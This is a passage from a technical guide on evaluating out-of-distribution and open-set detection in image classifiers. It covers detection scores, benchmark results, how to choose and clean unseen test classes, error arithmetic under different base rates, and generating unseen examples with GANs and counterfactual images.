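and the unfamiliarity score is the smallest $d_c$. If the features vary independently, this adds up the squared deviations from the mean, each measured in units of that feature's usual spread. Suppose snails average 0.9 on the shell feature with a spread of 0.1, and 0 on the hinge feature with a spread of 0.05. A bivalve with shell 0.8 and hinge 0.5 is 1 unit away on the first and 10 on the second, so its distance is 1 + 100 = 101. A half-hidden snail with shell 0.5 and no hinge is 4 units away on the first alone, for a distance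 of 16. Unlike the logits, this score can use the new feature. A simpler prototype distance ignores the spreads and takes the plain distance, or the angle, to the nearest class mean.

Kim and Yoon (*MahaVar*, 2026) found that images of known classes tend to lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, while images of unseen classes tend to lie fairly far from all of them. But the method assumes that every class forms a cloud of the same shape, which is far from true in some networks. Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of other classes. With the Mahalanobis score, the more accurate classifier had an FPR95 of 58% and the less accurate one 31%.

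Müller and Hein traced the failure to the length (norm) of the feature vector, which varied far more than the method assumes. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not their class was known. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so they can be mistaken for familiar ones. Scaling every feature vector to the same length before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. A tester who generates very simple pictures on blank backgrounds should check for this effect.

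The nearest-neighbour score, or k-NN, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance from the image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, as in the formula given by *MM++* (2026):

$$\text{k-NN distance} = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

k-NN helps when a class has two separate clusters, such as snails seen from the side and from above. The mean of that class lies between the clusters, where there are no snails, so an unseen animal that lands there is close to the mean but far from every training image. k-NN is weaker when there are many features, because a few training images can then become near neighbours of a great many inputs, including ones from unseen classes.

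### How the scores rank on current benchmarks

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores on classifiers for three photograph collections with 10, 100 and 200 known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger classifiers on a harder set of unseen classes near the known ones. The table gives average FPR95, where lower is better. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant that subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data.

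| Score | Near classes, three collections | Far classes, three collections | Fi-ImageNet-1k, eight classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 53% | 42% | 78% |
| Energy | 59% | 44% | 73% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49% | 37% | 73% |
| k-NN | 52% | 35% | 82% |

No score is best on every test. k-NN is the best of the four on far classes and the worst on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Its rank also changes between similar collections. On near classes with 10 known classes, it had an FPR95 of 34%, against 61% for energy, but with 100 known classes it did worse than energy, at 61% against 56%. The average AUROCs on near classes were between 83.7% and 84.2% for all four scores. In the plankton tests, plain confidence had the highest AUROC.

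To build Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues started from ImageNet test images whose official labels looked wrong, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray. Two annotators checked each image against similar known classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The final set has 655 images from 522 classes outside ImageNet's list of 1,000. Because these images come from the same collection as the known ones, differences in camera or framing do little to help a score separate the two. But the original labellers mistook every one of these images for a known class, so they are harder than a typical unseen input.

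Even the best of 21 scores on the best of the eight classifiers had an FPR95 of 64%. For EVA02, the most accurate classifier, the choice of unseen classes mattered more than the choice of score. With the best score for each test set, its FPR95 was 1% on photographs of plants, 17% on NINCO and 65% on Rozumnyi and colleagues' images. On those last images, its FPR95 ranged only from 66% to 75% across the four scores in the table. A team testing an existing system should therefore use the system's own score and spend its effort on choosing the unseen classes. A team still choosing a score should try several on its own classifier, since these rankings may not hold there.

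It is tempting to go further and fit a new score to the generated examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show how misleading the result can be. They fitted scores to known images plus half of the images from one unseen dataset, then tested them on the other half. They also repeated the fit with that dataset left out and only the other unseen datasets available. On a classifier's features, a fitted linear score did much better in the first test than in the second:

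| Known classes | AUROC, same dataset used for fitting | AUROC, dataset left out | AUROC of a score with nothing fitted to unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Much of what the fit had learned was how to recognise one dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did worse than the unfitted one once the dataset changed. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results in this way. A team that fits a score to one batch of generated larvae and tests it on another batch from the same generator runs the same risk, because the score may have learned to recognise that generator's images.

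### From acceptance rates to mistakes in use

A test of rejection measures the share of inputs from known classes that the system accepts and the share of inputs from unseen classes that it accepts. A user of the labels experiences a third quantity, the share of accepted inputs that come from unseen classes. This depends on both measured rates and on the base rate, which is how common inputs from unseen classes are.

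Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and 40% of unseen ones. If 10% of 1,000 inputs are unseen, the system accepts 855 known inputs and 40 unseen ones. The unseen inputs must be mislabeled, and they make up 4.5% of those accepted. If 40% of the inputs are unseen, the system accepts 570 known and 160 unseen inputs, and the mislabeled share rises to 22% with the same classifier and threshold.

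In general, with unseen share $u$ and acceptance rates $a_{\text{unseen}}$ and $a_{\text{known}}$,

$$\text{unseen share of accepted inputs} = \frac{u\,a_{\text{unseen}}}{u\,a_{\text{unseen}} + (1-u)\,a_{\text{known}}}$$

A tester can also use this calculation to find the largest acceptable share of unseen inputs. With these acceptance rates, the figure stays at or below 5% as long as unseen inputs make up no more than about 11% of the total.

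Rejections, by contrast, become more accurate as the base rate rises. At a base rate of 10%, the system rejects 45 known and 60 unseen inputs, so 43% of its rejections are mistakes. At 40%, it rejects 30 known and 240 unseen inputs, so only 11% are mistakes. Someone who reviews only the rejected inputs may think the system is improving while its accepted labels are getting worse.

The tester chooses how many examples from unseen classes to generate, so the raw share of errors in the test means little. The acceptance rates are the useful result. To estimate the share of errors in real use, the tester also needs the base rate, which has to come from another source, such as a hand-checked sample of real inputs. If the base rate is unknown, the tester can report the estimate for several plausible values.

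The acceptance rate is an estimate, with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ independent images. Rozumnyi and colleagues use this bound to show that their 655 images give a margin of less than 4 percentage points either way. With 100 images the margin can reach about 10 points, so an observed rate of 40% would be compatible with a true rate from 30% to 50%. Near-copies from one prompt are not independent, so their margin is wider.

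### When the system has to give a label

An absorption table lists the unseen classes in rows and the known classes in columns, and each cell contains the number of inputs from that unseen class that got that label. One more column holds the rejections. This invented example has 100 images of each unseen class:

| Unseen class | Snail | Copepod | Water flea | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussel larvae | 70 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
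| Ostracods | 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| Fibres | 2 | 58 | 5 | 35 |

The system accepts between 65% and 80% of each unseen class, so the three classes look alike by acceptance rate alone. However, it labels 88% of the accepted mussel larvae as snails and 89% of the accepted fibres as copepods, while it spreads the accepted ostracods over three classes, with 50% in the most common one. The largest cell in each row, as a share of the accepted images, is a simple measure of how concentrated the labels are.

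The table also lets the lake authority predict errors in its counts. Suppose a sample contains 100 snails and 200 mussel larvae, and the system labels 95 of the snails correctly. It will also label about 140 larvae as snails, giving a count of about 235 snails. Each column shows which unseen classes could inflate the count for that label. The tester should make the table once with the threshold and once without it, because the version without it will still be useful if someone changes the threshold.

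An absorption table doesn't rank mistakes by severity, but a class hierarchy can be used to do so, by counting the steps from the true class up to the first group that also contains the predicted class. For example, "tawny owl" might sit under "owl", "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". If the classifier wasn't trained on tawny owls, labelling one as a barn owl is then a mistake of 1 step, as a mallard 2 steps and as a trout 3 steps.

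The known classes limit how good this figure can be. If a classifier's list has mallards and trout but no owls, even its best label for a tawny owl is 2 steps away. Subtracting the smallest possible distance for each unseen class is fairer, because the classifier then gets no penalty for a gap in its list. The distances also depend on how the tree is drawn. Adding a level between "owl" and "bird" increases the distance for some mistakes even if the classifier stays the same, so comparisons make sense only within one tree.

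Some systems use the hierarchy to give a less specific answer, such as "some kind of bird". For example, a system can add up the probabilities within each group and choose the narrowest group whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose a classifier shown a tawny owl assigns probabilities of 0.40 to barn owl, 0.35 to snowy owl, 0.15 to mallard and 0.10 to trout. The total is 0.75 for owls and 0.90 for birds. If the threshold is 0.70, the system answers "some kind of owl", and if it is 0.85, "some kind of bird". Both answers are correct even though the training data contained no tawny owls.

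The method does little to prevent confident errors. If the classifier gives "barn owl" a probability of 0.98, the system will answer "barn owl" at either level. The probabilities in the broadest group always add up to 1, so the system can label a picture of a rock "some kind of animal". A system that answers "animal" to everything is correct about every owl, but its answers are too general to be useful. A test therefore has to report both how often the answers are correct and how specific they are.

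The scores of the runner-up classes can also help detect unseen classes. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that if a classifier labels an image "dog" but gives low scores to wolf and coyote, the image may not show a dog. The researchers retrained classifiers to preserve the usual order of the runners-up, and scored each image by the gap between its top logit and the average of the others. On near unseen classes, this cut FPR95 from 61% to 30% with 10 known classes, but only from 55% to 53% with 100 and from 55% to 52% with 200.

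Checking the runner-up classes to detect unseen ones can conflict with answering at a coarser level. If an unseen fox gets high scores for dog, wolf and coyote, a hierarchical system can correctly answer "some kind of canine", but a detector that checks the runners-up will miss the fox because it finds the pattern a dog would produce. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to count this response as a good answer or a missed detection.

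### Why a close mistake can be the worst one

Suppose a mushroom app has never been trained on the death cap, which is deadly, but knows the Caesar's mushroom, an edible lookalike in the same genus. It also knows a bracket fungus that is too tough to eat. The death cap is 1 step from the Caesar's mushroom (genus) and 4 from the bracket fungus (genus, family, order, class). Two classifiers label 100 death caps like this:

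| | Caesar's mushroom | Bracket fungus | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Classifier B | 10 | 90 | 3.7 |

A is much more sensible when judged by distance in the hierarchy. But it labels deadly mushrooms as edible eight times as often, and a forager is far more likely to believe a label that looks right. A is better for someone sorting photographs into folders for an expert, because most of its death caps end up with their relatives. A genus-level answer, "some kind of *Amanita*", would serve both users, since a careful forager would not eat a mushroom on that description.

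For the app, the right measure is the total penalty for a classifier's errors, with a penalty set for each cell of the absorption table. If calling a death cap edible has a penalty of 1,000 and calling it a bracket fungus has a penalty of 1, A's total is 80,020 and B's is 10,090. People who know what users do with the labels should set the penalties before the tester sees the results. If they can't agree on numbers, limits on certain cells may be enough. For example, the limit could be that no poisonous species is labeled edible in more than one image out of 1,000.

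### Weighing the different errors together

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) combines the severity of such errors in a single risk score. The method ranks the system's decisions by risk, without changing them, so that a person can check the riskiest first. It uses an estimated probability for each known class, plus a probability $P_0$ that the input is from an unseen class. If the system accepted the input, the input may be from an unseen class (false acceptance), with probability $P_0$, or from a known class other than the one chosen (misidentification), with the total probability of those other classes. If the system rejected the input, the input may be from a known class (false rejection), with probability $1 - P_0$.

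For example, suppose a system labels two images as snails:

| | Snail | Other known classes | Unseen | Risk, equal costs | Risk, false acceptance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Image 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Image 2 is more urgent to check if the two errors are equally harmful, but image 1 is more urgent if false acceptance is five times as harmful as misidentification. An ordinary confidence score would give the same ranking however harmful each error is.

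Erlygin and colleagues add a fourth term for rejected inputs. A badly blurred photograph of a known face can look unlike every face on the list, so $P_0$ is close to 1 and the rejection seems safe. The fourth term is large when the input doesn't fit any particular unknown person either, which suggests a poor image. Adding this term improved the overall ranking only slightly.

The weights mattered much more. On one face-recognition benchmark, ranking quality (0 is random, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.44 with equal weights to 0.83 with weights tuned on separate validation data. But tuning can hide poor detection of the rarer type of error. On a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the mistakes were false rejections. The tuned score detected those with an AUROC of 90%, but its AUROC for false acceptances was 20%, far worse than guessing. A tester who cares about unseen classes should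 therefore report each type of error separately, even if the system combines them.

"Mixed prior" means that the method treats the known classes as separate items and the unknown ones as a continuous range, not that the base rate varies. Erlygin and colleagues set the prior probability of an unseen input to 0.5 in every experiment, citing earlier evidence that the estimates are robust to this choice. The probabilities can still depend heavily on it. If an image fits the known classes three times as well as the unseen ones, $P_0$ is 25% when half of all inputs are unseen, but under 4% when a tenth are.

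## Choosing the unseen classes

A tester can get almost any acceptance rate by choosing the right unseen classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, their hand-checked set of 64 unseen classes. The detector with the best average was a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals (often as sea lions), 91% of the cat-faced spiders (barn spiders), 84% of the donuts (bagels), 73% of the chicken quesadillas (burritos) and 69% of the spaghetti bolognese (carbonara). On a test of only these five classes, it would accept an average of 83%.

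The choice of unseen classes also affects comparisons between methods. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks from ImageNet and a collection of scenes, using several rules to decide which classes were similar enough to the training data to count as known. The apparent performance of each detection method depended on the rule. A tester should therefore finalize the list of unseen classes before seeing any results and record why each class is on it.

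### Where the classes can come from

One option is to hold back a labelled class and retrain the classifier without it. If the encoder is frozen, this takes little compute because only the final layer needs retraining. *Open Horizons* (2025) describes a design that trains a linear head on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treats the other four as unseen. The held-back images are real and come from the same source as the known ones, but the retrained classifier is not the one in use.

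The test is invalid if the classifier is not retrained without the supposedly unseen class. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 33% for a detector on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The unseen class was meant to be memos, but the classifier had been trained on memos. Because the detector measured distance from the training data, it correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91%.

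Balachandran also gives a check for tests that someone else built. The tester trains a simple linear classifier on labeled examples to separate the supposedly unseen class from the known ones. If it separates them almost perfectly but no ordinary unfamiliarity score gets an AUROC above 65%, the class was probably in the original training data. Unfamiliarity scores also detect a new class poorly when it is merely difficult, but then the linear classifier separates it poorly too. The check flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated tests and only 1 of 32 clean ones.

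Held-out classes also tend to be more common than the classes that turn up later, because developers usually have labels for common things. In Bakhtiarvand and colleagues' seizure study, the held-out common types were harder to detect than the rare ones. Doctors use two of the four common types as catch-all categories when a recording has no more specific signs, so these two overlap with the remaining types. For one of them, the energy score's AUROC was 60% on new patients but 51% on patients whose other seizures had been in the training data. The score may therefore have been partly detecting new patients rather than a new seizure type.

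A taxonomy is a quick way to find siblings, which are classes under the same parent as a known class. For a classifier trained on barn owls, the other owls are siblings. Siblings often closely resemble the known class, so they are good for finding confident errors. But a taxonomy doesn't show which siblings live near the camera, and choosing only siblings misses lookalikes from distant branches, such as the fibres that a plankton classifier labelled as copepods.

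People who know the site can name classes that are likely to appear there. Images the system rejected can also help, but they leave out the unseen inputs that it confidently accepted. A language model can suggest classes the team hadn't thought of, and the team must judge which could occur. None of these sources provides a random sample of future inputs. As *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) points out, nobody can collect data from the future, so developers should expect some unseen classes to overlap heavily with known ones.

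The tester can also invent classes. An antelope with zebra stripes, for instance, would show whether stripes alone are enough to get the label "zebra". An invented class has no frequency in deployment, so its acceptance rate can't be used to estimate errors there. It may also not be new to the classifier, since pictures of some imaginary things, such as unicorns, are common on the web. *OODBench* (2026) objects similarly to collecting extremely rare categories, because they often have little practical relevance and may not differ much in meaning from the known ones.

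### Grading classes by difficulty

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, grade unseen classes separately for each classifier. Their candidates come from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They remove the known classes, broader and narrower versions of them, and things that usually appear together with a known class, such as pool tables with pool balls. From each remaining class they take 200 images and then proceed as follows:

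1. Run the classifier on 150 of the images and average its confidence. This average is the severity of the class.
2. Sort the classes by severity.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, and pick 11 evenly spaced windows, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. Measure AUROC at each level with the other 50 images of each class.

For class $y$, with $\kappa(x)$ the classifier's confidence on image $x$, the severity is

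$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x} \kappa(x)$$

Here is an invented example with four unseen classes and two classifiers:

| Unseen class | Severity for classifier A | Severity for classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Baboon | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Donkey | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With a window of two classes, the hardest level consists of donkeys and cheetahs for A, and donkeys and ostriches for B.

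Galil and colleagues applied this to 525 public classifiers. Detection got worse as the level rose and was close to guessing at level 10. Most of the unseen classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so difficulty depends heavily on the classifier. The viceroy butterfly was an exception. It has evolved to look like the monarch, a known class, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

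This is a reason to distrust fixed sets of "hard" images. One popular set, ImageNet-O, consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 network was confidently wrong on them. When Galil and colleagues tested all 525 classifiers on it, ResNet-50 came last.

The best classifiers tended to stay the best across levels when the score was the same, so a few levels are usually enough for choosing a classifier. Choosing a score takes more care, because replacing confidence with the ODIN score improved the strongest classifier's AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, but made some other classifiers worse. Accuracy on known classes had a correlation of 0.65 with average AUROC, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of classifiers, so it is a weaker guide when all the candidates are highly accurate.

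Results at level 10 are poor partly because of how the classes were selected, since that level collects the ones on which the classifier is most confident. These results show how bad the errors can get, but not how often such classes will occur. A tester without real images could grade a pilot batch of generated images and test on a new batch, but faults in the generator would affect both the grades and the test results.

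### Known classes hidden in the test

A more basic problem is that many "unseen" test images contain a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the test sets that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. These are some of their results:

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| "Easy" set of Vaze and colleagues | 53.4% |
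| "Hard" set of Vaze and colleagues | 41.6% |
| Set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes an unseen class overlaps with a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In other cases the class is new, but the picture also shows something known, such as a plate next to a table knife.

Suppose a system accepts 95% of known images and 20% of unseen ones, but 57% of the test images chosen as unseen also show a known class. The measured acceptance rate is 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 20%, or about 63%, more than three times the true rate for unseen images. A better classifier may score worse on this test because it recognises more of the known objects in the background.

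Cleaning the sets changed the results a lot. On Species, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 26 percentage points with confidence as the score and by 33 with the Mahalanobis score. On the uncleaned set, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained a known object. Contamination may also explain some of the poor results at Galil's hardest levels. Classifiers are often rightly confident about images of known objects, so sorting by confidence would push those images towards level 10.

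For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected all 5,879 images themselves and dropped any in which a known object was even partly visible. Many detectors did better than earlier tests had suggested, but of the eleven scores the team compared, only relative Mahalanobis and a score based on the angle between feature vectors improved on plain confidence fairly consistently.

### Removing differences in appearance

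Most NINCO images come from sources other than ImageNet, so they may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as in class. To isolate the effect of class, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took unseen classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the known classes. They removed broader and narrower versions of the known classes, then spent 20 hours picking classes that people could tell apart from the known ones by eye. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

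They tested nine scores on 13 networks. The table shows average AUROC for four of the scores, two of which (ViM and ASH-B) are newer methods that use the network's features:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |

On ImageNet-OOD, the newer methods' advantage of 4 to 6 points disappeared, and no score beat confidence by 1 point or more. Yang and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly detect changes in appearance. In one example, zooming in on a picture of an ostrich, a known class, left the classifier's confidence at 98%. ViM ranked the original picture as more familiar than 99% of the unseen images, but the zoomed picture as more familiar than only 62%.

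This seems to conflict with the results on NINCO, where some feature-based scores clearly beat confidence. But those gains were largest for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while Yang and colleagues used only networks trained on the 1,000 known classes. The remaining differences in appearance in NINCO may also have helped these scores. ImageNet-OOD excludes all living things to avoid inconsistencies in the taxonomy, so it can't be used to test how an animal classifier responds to other animals.

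### Where a new class begins

Both teams had to make judgement calls. Bitterwolf and colleagues left out Sumatran orangutans because the known class is named "orangutan", even though the Latin name given with it covers only the Bornean species. They counted northern elephant seals as distinct from sea lions, partly because elephant seals have no external ears. Yang and colleagues ask whether a cat is new to a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. The cat is new by label, but the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case its "dog" class covers animals in general.

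Long, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that this problem has no clean solution. Some benchmarks count an African bush elephant as unseen when "African elephant" is a known class. Long, Zhang and colleagues compare this to the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time and there is no clear point at which it stops being a heap. The paper proposes measuring how far an image is from the known classes instead of deciding whether it is new.

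To do so, they used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They split its features into one half for meaning and one for appearance, using captions in which they changed only the object or only the style. The distance of a test image in each half is its distance to the nearest known image, and they divided each distance into eight levels. From the lowest level of difference in meaning to the highest, the AUROC of most methods rose by nearly 40 points. (They also ran a version with generated images.)

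Grading by distance makes results less sensitive to the choice of cutoff and, unlike Galil's severity, doesn't depend on the classifier under test. But it does depend on CLIP, which may place two species close together even when the classifier separates them easily. Someone also still has to decide at what distance a known label becomes a mistake. A butterfly survey should count viceroys as unseen, while calling them monarchs might be acceptable in a children's app. Galil and colleagues leave this decision to the user, with one option to exclude lookalike animals and another to exclude lookalike objects, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

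### Classes from the encoder's pretraining

A class is only partly unseen if a pretrained encoder has already learned from it, which affects many published results. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached an AUROC of 96% for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of 85%, using a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has many pictures of cats, trucks and other CIFAR-10 classes. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 94.3% on the same test with a frozen DINOv3 encoder and no labels.

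Pretraining could help because the encoder has already seen the unseen classes, or because it produces better features in general. The most direct test is to pretrain twice, once with the unseen classes and once without. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) did this with photographs of office objects and found only a marginal difference. *OpenPatch* (2023) found a slight drop for 3D shapes when the classes were removed, and attributed most of it to the smaller amount of training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared NINCO classes that were in ImageNet-21k with ones that were not, and found that pretraining had similar effects on both. These results suggest that better features matter more, but the two retraining experiments used much smaller pretraining datasets than current encoders do.

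A model's prior exposure to the test images may matter more than its exposure to the class. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025), a CLIP-type model was about 14 points more accurate on test images with near-copies in its pretraining data than on the rest. Newly generated images are useful for testing because they are less likely to have such near-copies.

Researchers still disagree about how to define unseen classes for such models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids the issue by testing only networks trained solely on ImageNet. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) uses DINOv3 and acknowledges that a stricter test would require an audit of its pretraining images. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the label list and counts a concept as unseen for a model that fails to match the concept's pictures to its name. Across 560 concepts, some recent or fictional, 37 models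 recognised between 1% and 80% of the images.

A tester who can't settle the question can at least record what is known about each class. If the pretraining collection has a class list, looking up the class name and its synonyms is enough. For collections of captioned images, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a search that collects synonyms for the class, finds every caption that contains one, and filters out captions that use the word in another sense. For a collection of 400 million images, this means searching about 60 GB of text instead of 10 TB of images.

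But *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) cautions that such counts measure how often people mention a thing, not how often it is visible. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) also searches the images and counts the cases where picture and caption agree. If the developers have not released the collection, the entry is "unknown" unless the class is newer than the encoder.

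Bakhtiarvand and colleagues give a good example of such a record. Of their 206 patients, 30 were also in the encoder's pretraining data. Those 30 included only one of the 17 patients with rare seizure types, and the pretraining data contained none of that patient's seizure recordings. The pretraining used no seizure labels.

### A class list for a ten-class animal classifier

Imagine a wildlife reserve in East Africa with a camera classifier for ten animals: lion, leopard, African elephant, buffalo, white rhinoceros, plains zebra, giraffe, impala, warthog and spotted hyena. It resembles the classifiers in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which have a small trained head for Africa's "Big Five" on top of a frozen encoder. Suppose that the reserve's encoder was pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A first list could look like this:

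| Unseen class | Reason for including it | Label to watch for | In ImageNet's 1,000 classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Same family as leopard | Leopard | Yes |
| Striped hyena | Same family as spotted hyena | Spotted hyena | Yes, under "hyena" |
| Black rhinoceros | Same family as white rhinoceros | White rhinoceros | No |
| Bushpig | Same family as warthog | Warthog | No |
| Cattle | Rangers see strays from farms | Buffalo | Partly, as "ox" |
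| African wild dog | Rangers see passing packs | Spotted hyena | Yes |
| Donkey | Suggested by a language model, confirmed by rangers | Plains zebra | No |
| Ostrich | Rangers see them often | None expected | Yes |
| Person | Rangers, tourists and poachers | None expected | No, but many photographs show people |
| Pickup truck | Rangers drive them | None expected | Yes |
| Antelope with zebra stripes | Invented, to test the effect of stripes | Plains zebra or impala | No |

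The team also has to settle unclear cases before generating anything. African bush elephants count as known because they are African elephants. Lion cubs are also known, so a mistake on them is a failure to handle a change in appearance. The black rhinoceros is unseen only because the reserve counts the two rhinoceros species separately. The team leaves out pictures that show cattle and zebras together, since "zebra" would be a correct label.

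Black frames from a covered lens are worth testing separately, although they are not a class. Bitterwolf and colleagues use sets of 400 very simple images for such tests, and suggest that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. One modern network with the Mahalanobis score accepted every black image.

The team could also retrain the head without leopards, and then without impalas, to get results on real photographs. For the generated images, covering many classes is better than making many images of a few, because acceptance rates can differ widely between classes. Six hundred images spread over twelve classes will usually be more informative than the same number spread over three.

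Finally, the team should report each class separately and use an average only if it is weighted by how common each class is among the unseen inputs. Suppose the system accepts 2% of the pictures of people and trucks, 50% of the cattle and 80% of the cheetahs. The plain average is 44%. But if people and trucks make up 70% of the unseen inputs at the reserve, cattle 25% and cheetahs 5%, the system will accept about 18% of all unseen inputs there.

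## Generating the examples

The reserve now has a list of eleven unseen classes and needs pictures of them. Researchers have published many ways to generate inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes, but they designed most of these methods for training classifiers to reject unfamiliar inputs. An image can help with training even if nobody can say what it shows. Testing is stricter, because the tester has to know that none of the classifier's possible labels is right before counting its answer as a mistake.

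Some methods start from the known classes and move away from them. Others start from the name of a new class.

### Mixing known classes

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, were, as far as they knew, the first to use a generative adversarial network (GAN) for open-set classification. In a GAN, two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Here the generator also receives a code for the class it should draw. With three classes, (1, 0, 0) might mean snail and (0, 1, 0) copepod. The method, G-OpenMax, has four steps:

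1. Train the GAN and an ordinary classifier on the known classes.
2. Give the generator a random mixture of codes, such as (0.6, 0.4, 0), whose weights add up to 1.
3. Treat the class with the largest weight as the image's expected label, and keep the image only if the classifier gives it a different one.
4. Train a new classifier with the kept images as an extra class called "unknown".

This worked on handwritten digits. After training on the digits 2 to 7, the generator drew shapes that looked like 8 and 9, presumably because 8 and 9 are made of similar strokes. On ImageNet photographs, the mixtures looked like unrealistic objects or like a single known class, and G-OpenMax brought no obvious improvement. Ge and colleagues suggest that classes of photographs have too few features in common. A mixture of snail and copepod probably wouldn't look like a mussel larva either.

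Step 3 also makes the kept images poor test examples. Suppose the mixture has most of its weight on the digit 3 and the generator produces something like an 8. If the classifier labels it 3, G-OpenMax discards the image as an ordinary 3, even though this is the kind of absorption a tester wants to find.

### Moving away from a real image

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image $x$ of a known class. An encoder $E$ turns the image into a list of numbers, its latent code, and a generator $G$ turns codes back into images. The method then looks for a code $z$ close to that of the real image for which the classifier gives every known class a low logit. It minimises

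$$\lVert z - E(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{C_i(G(z))}\Big)$$

where $C_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$. The first term is the squared distance from the starting image. The second becomes small only when all the logits are low. It equals the negative log-probability of an imaginary extra class, "unknown", whose logit is always 0.

These invented codes show how the two terms pull against each other:

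| Code | Logits | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting image, a snail | 4, 1, 0 | 0 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| A short distance away | −1, −2, −3 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 2.69 |
| Further away | −5, −6, −7 | 9 | 0.01 | 9.01 |

The second code has the lowest total. The third has lower logits, but its distance adds more to the total than the lower logits take away. In practice, the method picks a training image at random, encodes it, adjusts the code by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, and decodes the result. Neal and colleagues made 6,400 images this way for each experiment and trained a new classifier with them as the "unknown" class.

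They compared this classifier with a plain confidence threshold and with their own version of G-OpenMax, which mixed the codes of two real images and kept the results that got a confidence below 0.5. The table shows average AUROC on unseen classes:

| Images | Confidence threshold | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| House numbers | 88.6% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
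| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 57.7% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the improvement is about 2 points, while the standard deviation across different choices of known classes is about 4 points.

Using counterfactual images to test the classifier that guided their creation would be circular. The optimisation lowers that classifier's logits, so the classifier will tend to score the images as unfamiliar even if it handles real mussel larvae badly.

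### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

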